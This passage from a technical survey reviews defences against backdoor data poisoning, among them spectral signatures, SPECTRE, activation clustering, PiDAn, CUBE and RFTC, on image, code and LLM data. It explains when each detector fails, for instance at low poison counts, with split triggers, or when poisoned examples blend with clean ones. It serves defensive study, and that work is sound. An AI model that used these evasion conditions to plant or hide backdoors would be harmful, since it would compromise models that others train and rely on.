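CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class and trained a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers. They call these 5% and 10% attacks, measured against the number of clean images in the class. The poisoned images make up 4.8% or 9.1% of the class examined, which includes them, and only 0.5% or 1% of the full training set.

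"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested 18 backdoors at each poison count, with varying classes, shapes, colours and positions. With 500 poisoned images per attack, 19 of the 9,000 remained after the removal step, a recall of 99.8%. With 250 per attack, 116 of 4,500 remained, a recall of 97.4%. After retraining, the attack success rate was within two percentage points of the rate at which a cleanly trained model makes the same mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 94%, so deleting some clean images along with the poisoned ones did little harm.

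In the hardest case, where the target class was "bird", 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, compared with 7 of 500. But the model had also learned the backdoor less well from 250 images, with an attack success rate of 74%, compared with 90% from 500. A model that has only partly learned a trigger probably represents it more weakly, which would reduce ‖Δ‖ as well as ε, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

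The other backdoors show a similar pattern. At 250 images, five backdoors left more than one poisoned image behind, and all five had attack success rates below 90%. The 12 with rates above 95% left at most one each. The detector thus tended to miss more images from the less effective backdoors. Even the 57 surviving images produced only a 2.0% attack success rate after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a clean model.

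Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class to check whether a more varied class would hide the signal. In eight tests, the method still removed every poisoned car image from the merged class. For VGG, another classifier design, they report results only for the higher number of poisoned images, because the lower number often failed to implant the backdoor. In the worst of those runs, the method missed 23 of 500 poisoned images.

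### SPECTRE and lower poison counts

The 2018 tests used at least 250 poisoned images. SPECTRE, a 2021 successor to the method, was tested on as few as 15. It addresses the problem in the two-dimensional example, where natural variation in one direction masks the poison in another.

Its main idea is whitening, or rescaling the data so that the clean representations have equal variance in every direction. In the example, halving the horizontal coordinates gives the clean data a variance of 1 in both directions. At a poison rate of 1%, the vertical variance is 1.99, which is now larger than the horizontal variance, and poisoned examples score about 99 on average while clean ones score about 1.

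Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which is designed to be nearly accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. The estimator finds a combination of coordinates in which the data vary more than expected under a normal distribution, deletes the most extreme points, and repeats until no such combination is found.

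Estimating the covariance takes many examples, since the number required grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to fewer main directions. Keeping too few can discard the direction that contains the poison, and keeping too many can make the covariance estimate unreliable. Detecting one weak attack required at least 85 directions, while detecting another attack required at most 55. SPECTRE therefore tries different numbers of directions and keeps the one that gives the highest average suspicion score.

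The score itself is also different. For a whitened representation *h*, it is

τ = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(4(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix and tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. A direction with the variance expected of clean data gets a weight of 1, and the direction with the greatest excess gets e⁴, or about 55. The score can therefore pick up poison that spreads over several directions. SPECTRE then deletes 1.5 times the assumed poison count, as the original method does.

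The table shows both methods on trucks with a single coloured pixel, labelled as deer. The class had 5,000 clean images.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Found by original method | Found by SPECTRE | Attack success after original method | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 249 | 88.0% | 0.1% |
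| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 59 | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At 125 images, the original method deleted only clean deer images, and the backdoor became stronger. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. The original method also did much worse at 250 images than in the 2018 paper, where even the hardest case left only 57 behind, so the choice of classes and trigger evidently matters a great deal.

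Weak learning of the backdoor cannot explain all of these failures. In another attack, the poisoned images did show deer, but they were altered to be harder to recognise and marked with a pattern in each corner. With 62 of these images, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. The original method found none of them, and SPECTRE found them all. The original method also failed with a larger number of poisoned images. When the trigger was a faint ripple across the image, it found 19 of 500 poisoned images, while SPECTRE found 493.

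SPECTRE found nothing in any test with 15 poisoned images, but none of those attacks had a success rate above 2%. It had a more serious weakness when the attacker divided the trigger among three pixels, putting one in each poisoned image and using all three together at test time. In tests on nine other pairs of classes, with 125 poisoned images each, SPECTRE found at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs, and those three backdoors had success rates between 21% and 54%. When the trigger was a single pixel, SPECTRE found at least 118 of the 125 for each of the same nine pairs.

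In these tests, both methods were given the true number of poisoned examples, but SPECTRE did not need the target class as an input. It scored every class and picked the one with the highest average score, which was correct whenever the attack success rate exceeded 33%. Filtering only that class would avoid needless deletions from the other nine.

### From images to code

Models that write text or code have no small set of labels, so the defender has to examine the whole dataset as one group and loses the advantage of a higher poison rate within the target class. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) encountered this problem in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* with models that suggest names for functions. Their triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change the function's behaviour.

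They scored each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten singular vectors instead of just the first. In the two-dimensional example, using both directions would make poisoned examples detectable at a 1% poison rate, with average squared scores of about 103 for poisoned examples and 5 for clean ones. However, each extra direction also adds ordinary variation to the scores.

At a 1% poisoning rate, recall ranged from 0% to 100%. For one model trained on Java code with a fixed trigger, recall was 99.6% using representations from the final state of the encoder, which reads the input, and 0% using those from the attention mechanism, which selects parts of the input as the model writes its answer. When the trigger was randomly varied dead code, recall was 3.9% with the encoder and 0% with the attention mechanism. For a second model, which read code as syntax trees, recall on the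 fixed trigger was 0% with the encoder and 64.5% with the attention mechanism. At a 5% poisoning rate, the better representation gave at least 96% recall in every test where the backdoor produced one fixed name. These tests don't show how well the method works when there are few poisoned examples, since even 1% of these training sets was 4,000 to 5,000 examples.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, used far fewer examples, but for an attack without an explicit trigger, which paired ordinary requests with insecure code. When 60 of about 1,200 examples (5%) were poisoned, spectral signatures on the model CodeT5+ had a recall of 28% and a precision of 14%. When 20% were poisoned, recall was 25% and precision 50%. Improta concludes that detection suffers when poison is scarce, but precision rose mostly because there was more poison to find. Random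 selection would have a precision of 5% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the detector did 2.8 times as well as chance at the lower rate and 2.5 times as well at the higher one.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* by Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) is the fullest test of the method's settings on code. The models summarised Python functions, and the backdoor made them describe a function as loading safely from disk. The researchers combined three kinds of trigger with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and tried 28 versions of the detector against each of the nine resulting attacks. The versions differed in the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data deleted (10% or 15%). The researchers then retrained the models and measured attack success, which had been 100% without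 a defence.

| Poison rate | Mean attack success after defence, 1–3 singular vectors | Mean attack success after defence, 10–50 singular vectors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At a 1% poison rate, the number of vectors mattered a great deal. The first few vectors presumably reflected ordinary differences between programs, and the poison appeared only in later ones. Le and colleagues recommend using few vectors at high poison rates, but the differences at 5% and 10% are well within the margins of error.

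The defence worked best at the lowest poison rate, probably because the share of data deleted did not depend on that rate. At 1%, the detector could delete 10 to 15 examples for every poisoned one, so even a mediocre ranking would catch most of the poison. At 10%, it could delete only 1 to 1.5 examples for every poisoned one. The good result at 1% therefore required deleting clean examples that made up at least 9% of the dataset, though this had little effect on the quality of the summaries.

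The other settings mattered less consistently. Deleting 15% instead of 10% lowered mean attack success from 78% to 67%. CodeBERT's representations worked somewhat better against two kinds of trigger and CodeT5's against the third. Ten vectors, the usual choice, was often far from the best setting. Against randomly varied dead code at a 5% poison rate, it left attack success at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4%. But the researchers found the best setting by measuring attack success afterwards, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. They point out that a defender would not know the poison rate either.

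Recall was also a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. Across all the tests, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. The backdoor depends on the poisoned examples that remain, and a recall of 90% leaves ten times as many at a 10% poison rate as at 1%.

Another test at the 1% rate used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent language model for code. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 cut attack success from 100% to 50% for the randomly varied trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for one adapted to each program. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been very few triggered test inputs. The fixed trigger still worked 100% of the time, although 99.92% of the remaining data was clean. The starting rate was 1%, so the detector had removed more than 90% of the poison. If the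 training set was about as large as the Python set from 2020, roughly 300 poisoned examples remained, which is more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining.

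## Clustering activations and outputs

Spectral signatures ranks the examples in a class, but the defender must decide how many to delete. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which divides each class into two groups and tests whether either group consists of poisoned examples.

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that after training on the suspect data, the model represents poisoned and clean examples of the same class in clearly different ways. There is good reason to expect this. If an attacker adds stickers to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits, the poisoned pictures still contain the features of a stop sign, and the model must represent stop signs and speed limits differently to tell the clean ones apart.

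### How activation clustering works

The defender goes through these steps:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and group them by class.
3. Reduce each set of activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
4. Split each class into two clusters with *k*-means.
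5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

With two clusters, *k*-means starts from two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance from points to centres. This total is always smaller with two centres than with one, unless all the points are identical, so *k*-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore propose three tests for the last step.

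The retraining test, called exclusionary reclassification, trains a new model without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the removed examples. A model trained without the poison should classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. If *l* of the removed examples get the label they had in the dataset and *p* get the most common other label, the test treats the cluster as poisoned when *l*/*p* is below 1. In the original experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The researchers found this test the most reliable, but it requires an extra training run.

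The size test takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, no more unevenly than 30/70, while classes with 15% poison split 15/85. A defender who believes that at most 20% of a class could be poisoned would therefore suspect any cluster containing less than 20% of the class. At high poison rates, poisoned classes can split like clean ones. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71, much like the most uneven clean classes.

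The silhouette test measures how well two clusters describe the data. For one example, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster. Its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). The average over the class is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 if the split is arbitrary. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean classes between 0.07 and 0.11, so the researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

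### The original results

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit up. In the LISA traffic sign dataset, they put a shape like a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. In film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

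Clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. Accuracy on MNIST was 99.97% at a poison rate of 10% and almost the same at 15% and 33%. It was 100% on the traffic signs at 15% and 33%, and 100% on the reviews at 10%. The poison was not rare in any of these tests. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so 10% is roughly 600 images, and the poisoned cluster of reviews had 479 members. The researchers could not test much lower rates on the traffic signs, because the model did not learn the backdoor when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned.

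### How a small group gets absorbed

A class may contain natural subgroups, such as sitting and running dogs. *K*-means can make only one split, so it may separate these subgroups instead of the poison. Splitting *n* points into groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, whose centres are a distance *D* apart, reduces the total squared distance to the centres by *n*₁*n*₂*D*²/*n*. Separating poisoned from clean examples at poison rate ε therefore reduces it by *n*ε(1 − ε)*D*², which has the same factor ε(1 − ε) as the covariance formula for spectral signatures. Separating two equal natural subgroups whose centres are a distance *d* apart reduces it by *nd*²/4.

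*K*-means therefore tends to separate the poison only if *D* is greater than *d* / (2√(ε(1 − ε))), with distances measured after the reduction to ten dimensions. The poison has to be 1.7 times as far from the clean data as the natural subgroups are from each other at a poison rate of 10%, 5 times as far at 1%, and about 16 times as far at 0.1%.

If the poison is closer than that, it ends up in one or both of the natural clusters. The class then splits roughly in half and passes the size test. It also passes the retraining test, because the removed cluster is almost entirely clean and the new model gives most of it the expected label.

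To examine this risk, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. They still separated the poison almost perfectly. They explain that the model did not have to distinguish 7, 8 and 9, since all three had the same label. That would make *d* small. Clustering the raw pixels, where no training has suppressed natural variation, was 90.8% accurate at a poison rate of 33% but only 58.6% accurate at 10%.

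Activation clustering did much worse on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, tested it on nine pairs of classes, each with two kinds of trigger, a single coloured pixel and a faint picture over the whole image. Each attack mislabelled 500 images, which made up about 9% of the target class. When the poisoned images were cars labelled as cats or dogs, recall was above 90% and the false-positive rate was below 1%. In the other 14 tests, the false-positive rate was between 14% and 50%, and in seven of them recall was below 60%.

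When the researchers overlaid a picture on dogs and labelled them as cats, recall was 45% and the false-positive rate 50%. An even split of the class, unrelated to the poison, would give about the same rates. Chan and Ong suspect that CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs resemble each other too closely for their activations to separate. In the formula, *D* is smaller for these classes than for digits or traffic signs.

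### Clustering gradients in *Poison as a Cure*

Chan and Ong's own method clusters input gradients, which measure how the model's error on an image changes as each pixel changes. A backdoored model is very sensitive to the pixels that contain the trigger, so the gradients of poisoned images should share a pattern resembling it. The method finds the top singular vector of the gradients in each class, projects every gradient onto it, and fits two bell curves to the projections. It takes the class whose curves are furthest apart to be the target. It then measures the error against each of the other labels to find which class the poisoned images came from, and clusters once more to pick out the images themselves.

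The "variable-sized" attacks in the subtitle vary in the size of the trigger, from one pixel to the whole image. The number of poisoned images varied much less. With 500 poisoned images, the method identified the target class in all 18 attacks. Recall ranged from 84% to 100%, and the false-positive rate was at most 3.2%.

The lowest number of poisoned images tested was 250, just under 5% of the target class. For those tests, Chan and Ong report how well the repaired model worked, but not how many poisoned images the method found. The repaired model correctly classified between 80% and 98% of images containing the trigger. However, the repair also trains the model on images from other classes with the recovered trigger pattern added, so it might succeed even if the filter missed much of the poison.

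Their theory suggests that the method would get worse at lower poison rates. Suppose poisoned gradients contain a signal μ and all gradients contain random noise with variance η in every direction. With unlimited data, the matrix of average products of the gradients' coordinates is exactly εμμᵀ + η*I*, where ε is the poison rate, and its top direction is μ for any ε above zero. The bound on the number of misclassified images in a finite sample includes the term η/(ε‖μ‖³), which grows as ε falls. The assumption of equal noise in every direction also rules out natural subgroups, the main problem for activation clustering.

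### PiDAn's tests

Even if the clusters are good, the defender has to recognise which classes are poisoned. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the silhouette score does this on 20 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 43 classes of German traffic signs. Poison rates were high, with 400 poisoned images and 800 clean ones in a poisoned ImageNet class. Yet clean and poisoned classes alike had silhouette scores between about 0.08 and 0.14, so no threshold separated them. These results are for the simplest of the paper's three attacks, which pasted a coloured square onto mislabelled images.

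| Silhouette threshold | Poisoned ImageNet classes flagged | Clean ImageNet classes flagged | Poisoned sign classes flagged | Clean sign classes flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 51.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.12 | 8.0% | 19.5% | 66.7% | 32.4% |
| 0.14 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 18.8% |

At some thresholds, the silhouette score was more likely to flag clean classes than poisoned ones. The clusters were more informative than the scores. When the researchers applied activation clustering only to classes they knew to be poisoned, recall was between 71% and 83% across the three attacks, with false-positive rates between 7% and 17%. They did not try the retraining test, which had worked best in the original experiments.

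Wang and colleagues also tested spectral signatures, deleting the top-scoring 15% of examples. On ten pairs of ImageNet classes, this removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned images, and the backdoors mostly survived. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 15% of a class of 1,200 is 180 images, so even a perfect ranking would have left 220 poisoned ones behind. The ranking was excellent in three of the ten pairs, where at least 157 of the 180 deleted images were poisoned. In two others, the method removed fewer than the 60 expected from random deletion.

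Wang and colleagues instead propose PiDAn, which first subtracts the directions that account for 95% of a class's variation, on the theory that these mostly describe clean images. It then weights the examples so that the weighted sum of their remainders is as long as possible. Poisoned examples tend to have remainders that point the same way, which gives them different weights from the rest. If two bell curves fit the weights much better than one, PiDAn flags the class and uses *k*-means on the weights to find the poison. It needs a small set of trusted clean examples to centre the data.

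At the strictest threshold, PiDAn flagged at least 88% of poisoned classes and at most 5.5% of clean ones. Within poisoned classes, its recall was above 95%, with false-positive rates between 3% and 13%. Its score for poisoned classes also fell at lower poisoning rates, dropping below the threshold when the number of poisoned images was 5% of the number of clean ones, or about 40 in an ImageNet class. The backdoors were weaker at that rate too, but they still succeeded 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on the traffic signs.

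Latent separability can also fail because some attacks are designed to make the representations of poisoned examples blend with those of clean ones, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### Clustering text by representation

CUBE applies the same idea to text. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) proposed it as a simple baseline in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. It replaces *k*-means with HDBSCAN, which *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a density clustering algorithm. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points separated by emptier regions. It does not require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated points unclustered. CUBE then removes the outliers as suspected poison.

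A small, tight group of poisoned examples can therefore form its own cluster even if a class also has large natural subgroups. But those subgroups may form separate clusters too. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on trivia questions at a poison rate of 10%. The backdoor made the model end its answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. CUBE reduced the attack success rate from at least 95% to 0% for three kinds of trigger, but accuracy on clean questions fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the representations CUBE uses, the clean examples formed two distant clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. Accuracy may have fallen because CUBE deleted clean examples in the smaller of their two clusters.

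CUBE did far worse at the lowest poison rate tested. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), it lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points at a poison rate of 0.3% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The standard training set has 6,920 sentences, so 0.3% is about 21 examples, which may be too few to form a dense region.

### Clustering responses by their words

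For models that write text, the responses in the training data may be easier to group than the model's activations. A backdoor that always produces the same message needs training examples that contain the message, however well the attacker disguises the trigger. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, use this fact in a two-stage method called RFTC.

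In the first stage, a small reference model produces its own response to each input. RFTC divides the response in the training data into sentences and calculates the share of each sentence's two-word sequences that also appear in the reference response. If the share is below 10% for any sentence, RFTC treats the example as suspicious. The reference model can be weak. For translation, the researchers used one with 78 million parameters to protect a model with 7 billion.

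The second stage converts each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which has one coordinate per word and gives most weight to words that are frequent in that response but rare in the others. *K*-means then divides the vectors into up to ten clusters. RFTC keeps the cluster with the largest average distance from its centre as clean and deletes the others, because poisoned responses repeat the same words and so vary less than ordinary ones.

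On two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, recall was between 96% and 100% with no false positives, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. The triggers included rare words, pairs of interjections and a particular sentence structure. The outputs they triggered were fixed sentences, such as "But this is a wrong answer."

The lowest rate tested was 1% of a sample of 10,000 translations, or 100 poisoned examples, for each fixed sentence. The attacks with rare words and interjections used three different sentences, so their total poison rate appears to have been 3%, which fits the published scores. The table shows results at the lowest setting, with and without the first stage.

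| Trigger | Recall, clustering only | False-positive rate, clustering only | Recall, both stages | False-positive rate, both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare words | 99.7% | 23.2% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Interjection pairs | 67.8% | 23.5% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Sentence structure | 99.0% | 43.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

At poison rates of 2% and 5%, clustering alone had no false positives. The first stage helps at 1% because it flags every poisoned example but only about 15% of clean ones, which raises the poison rate to about 6% before clustering. Recall was still only 65.4%, or about two-thirds, which suggests that *k*-means put one of the three poisoned groups in the clean cluster. That would leave about 100 poisoned examples in the data, all training the model to give the same response.

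RFTC can also delete clean data. On the three original datasets, which contained no poison, it deleted 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples.

If the target behaviour has no fixed wording, the second stage has nothing to group. In Khilar's example, the backdoor makes a model agree with the user's wrong guess about a capital city. The poisoned answers name different cities and need not share any words that clean answers lack. The first stage might flag them if the reference model gives the right capitals, but the clustering would have no basis for grouping them. The gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could lead to a worse result, because random strings have little in common. RFTC treats the most scattered cluster as clean, so it might keep the gibberish and delete a group of ordinary responses on a single topic.

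Open-ended tasks are also a problem for the first stage. Two good answers to a request for advice may share almost no two-word sequences, so comparison with a reference response would flag many clean examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging responses to open-ended questions is an unsolved problem for their method.

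## Why group-based signals weaken as poison becomes rarer

In both spectral signatures and *k*-means clustering, the signal is proportional to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the poison rate and Δ is the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. When ε is small, reducing it a hundredfold weakens the signal as much as reducing the distance between the two averages tenfold. Several theorems give the distance required for detection at a given poison rate.

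### A distance that guarantees detection

Tran and colleagues prove that spectral signatures works if the groups are far enough apart. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Their Lemma 3.1 requires

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

There is then a cutoff along the top direction with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. Flagging everything beyond the cutoff would give a defender recall above 1 − ε and precision above 50%.

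The required distance is about 7.7σ at a poison rate of 10%, 11σ at 5% and 24σ at 1%. In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the lemma would require a distance of about 1,900σ.

The 1/ε comes from two steps in the proof. One uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most a fraction σ²/*t*² of any group lies further than *t* from the group's average along a given direction. Keeping that fraction below ε requires a cutoff about σ/√ε from the average. At a 1% poison rate this is 10σ, though 2.6σ would be enough for normally distributed data. The other step ensures that the top direction points roughly towards Δ, which requires the poison to contribute more than σ² to the variance.

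The lemma also assumes that the defender knows the exact averages and covariances. Corollary A.2 in the same paper replaces them with estimates from *n* examples in *d* dimensions. The lemma's constant rises from 6 to 10, no representation may be extremely long, and *n* must be at least of the order of *d* log *n* / ε. Since the poison count *k* is ε*n*, *k* must exceed *d* log *n* times an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the corollary would require about 545 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 with 64 dimensions, and about 94,000 in a class of 100 million with 5,120 dimensions. These counts are so high because the proof uses a separate estimate of the poisoned group's spread, and a small group gives a poor estimate in many dimensions.

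These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier two-dimensional example of spectral signatures, σ² is 4 and the groups are 10 apart, so the lemma gives a guarantee only at poison rates of 24% or more, but the method found the right direction at rates down to about 3.1%. In the 2018 experiments, Tran and colleagues published statistics for two attacks. Assuming 500 poisoned images each, the gap between the groups was about 4σ in one and 6σ in the other. The lemma requires 8σ at that rate, yet the method missed at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images in any of the 18 attacks of that size.

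A high poison rate doesn't guarantee detection either, because the distance also matters. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), clustering had a recall of zero on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, and spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance. The paper doesn't explain these results.

### The threshold in pure noise

Lemma 3.1 applies to almost any kind of clean data. A more precise result exists for the simplest kind, in which the clean representations are random noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. With unlimited examples, any amount of poison would make Δ the direction of greatest variance. In a finite sample, some directions have more variance than others by chance, so the poison has to add enough variance along Δ to stand out from them.

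Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, considered *n* examples in *d* dimensions, with a true variance of 1 in all but a few directions. They showed that the largest variance in the sample separates from the rest only if the true variance in some direction exceeds 1 + √(*d*/*n*). Below that threshold, the largest sample variance approaches (1 + √(*d*/*n*))², as it would if no direction were special. Their proof covers complex-valued normal data with at least as many examples as dimensions, and they conjectured that the threshold is the same for real-valued data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010) proved the conjecture in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*. *EigenTrack* (2025) uses the same threshold to tell structure from noise in the activations of language models.

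Poison raises the variance along Δ from σ² to about σ² + ε‖Δ‖². Putting this into the threshold and multiplying by *n* gives the condition

*k*‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(*dn*).

The left side contains only the poison count and the relative distance between the groups. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) derive the same combination by writing the poisoned dataset as a clean one plus a single added pattern of overall size ‖Δ‖√*k*. Clean examples don't contribute to that pattern, but they increase the noise around it.

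With 250 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 and 64 dimensions, the poisoned and clean groups must be about 1.5σ apart to be detectable. With the same 250 among 100 million examples in 5,120 dimensions, a common width for models of around 13 billion parameters, they must be about 53σ apart. More data makes the variance estimates more precise, so the smallest detectable excess variance falls from 11% of σ² to 0.7%. But the excess that 250 examples produce at a given distance shrinks as 1/*n*, while the noise shrinks only as 1/√*n*.

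The table shows how the required distance grows when the poison count stays at 250 and the representation has 5,120 dimensions. The last column gives the distance beyond which only 250 clean examples lie, assuming that the searcher already knows the direction of Δ and that the clean data follow a normal distribution.

| Examples | Poison rate | Lemma 3.1 | Noise threshold | Direction already known |
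|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 15σ | 5.3σ | 2.2σ |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 155σ | 17σ | 3.7σ |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 1,549σ | 53σ | 4.7σ |

The figures are illustrative, because no real model produces representations that are pure noise. Just above the noise threshold, the top direction also points only partly towards Δ, so useful detection needs a somewhat larger distance. Still, the last column barely grows. Most of the extra distance in the other two columns is needed to find the right direction. Someone who knew that direction from another source could pick out the poisoned group at a distance far too small for spectral signatures to work.

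### Natural variation makes it harder

In real representations, both chance and natural variation can hide the poison, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce natural variation. In the statistics Tran and colleagues published for cats, the clean class of 5,000 images had a variance of about 207 along the top direction. The cars labelled as cats were about 81 away from the clean average, so they would need to make up roughly 3.3% of the class, or 170 images, for the variance they add to reach 207 on its own. With 500,000 clean cats and the same distance, it would take about 17,000 poisoned images. The true numbers would be somewhat lower if clean cats also vary along Δ, but they would still grow in proportion to the clean data.

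*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs an extreme case in which the clean data have a large variance in every direction except one, and all the poison lies along that one. As the variance elsewhere grows, the top direction gets arbitrarily close to perpendicular to the poison. For the poison's direction to become the top one, its contribution ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² has to exceed σ², so the clean and poisoned groups must be about 10σ apart at a 1% poison rate and about 790σ apart at 0.00016%. The 1/ε in Lemma 3.1 therefore reflects a real limit of spectral signatures on unfavourable data, although the constant 6 is larger than necessary.

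Whitening without SPECTRE's robust estimate fails on the same example, because it evens out the excess that the poison created along with everything else.

### The backdoor does not weaken in step

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show why an attack can survive dilution that hides it from these detectors. In their theory, an attacker succeeds with a number of poisoned examples of the order of

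(VC + log(1/δ)) / η,

where η is the tolerated share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, δ is the tolerated chance that the whole attack fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the class of possible models is. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, so the poison rate can be arbitrarily small.

The result requires spare capacity: some model in the class must be able to give triggered inputs the attacker's label without changing its answers on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack is impossible if no such model exists. A linear classifier has spare capacity whenever the data leave some directions unused, because a trigger can point along one of them. With enough unused dimensions, even a randomly chosen direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data. The theory covers two-class classification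 and assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a model with no training errors. Language models do not meet these conditions, but in the 250-document result, the number of poisoned documents needed also did not depend on the amount of clean data.

The largest standard run in that experiment used about 22 times as much training data as the smallest. With that increase, the distance in Lemma 3.1 grows 4.7-fold. The noise threshold grows 2.2-fold, and more if the larger model also has wider representations. Unless training moves the poisoned documents further from the clean ones by a similar factor, a detector that worked on the small dataset can fail on the large one even though the backdoor works equally well in both.

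### Whether training separates the groups

Training can increase the distance between the groups, ‖Δ‖, which is why the spectral signatures method uses learned representations instead of raw pixels. But ‖Δ‖ would have to grow about 3.2-fold to make up for a tenfold drop in the poison rate. Once the model responds reliably to the trigger, there is no obvious reason why more clean data would push the groups further apart.

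An effect called neural collapse works in the opposite direction. In a classifier trained until it makes almost no errors, the final representations of all examples with the same label tend to gather around one point. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned. Clean images from the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the centre of the target class. With the trigger added, their averages were 1.1 to 1.8 units away, which is less than the target class's overall spread of 2.2. The last layer may therefore be a poor choice for the defender to examine if training has merged the poisoned examples with the class they imitate.

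Granziol's theory concerns a different signal, the curvature of the model's error as its input changes. In a simplified model of a wide neural network, this curvature grows with the square of the backdoor's effect, but it vanishes when the model represents triggered inputs almost identically to the poisoned training examples. A backdoor can then be fully effective without leaving a visible trace in the curvature. In Granziol's experiments with a small additive trigger, attack success rose at poison rates too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature. A trigger that subtly warped the whole image was easier to find and produced a visible pattern at a poison rate of 0.1%.

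### What the attacker can choose

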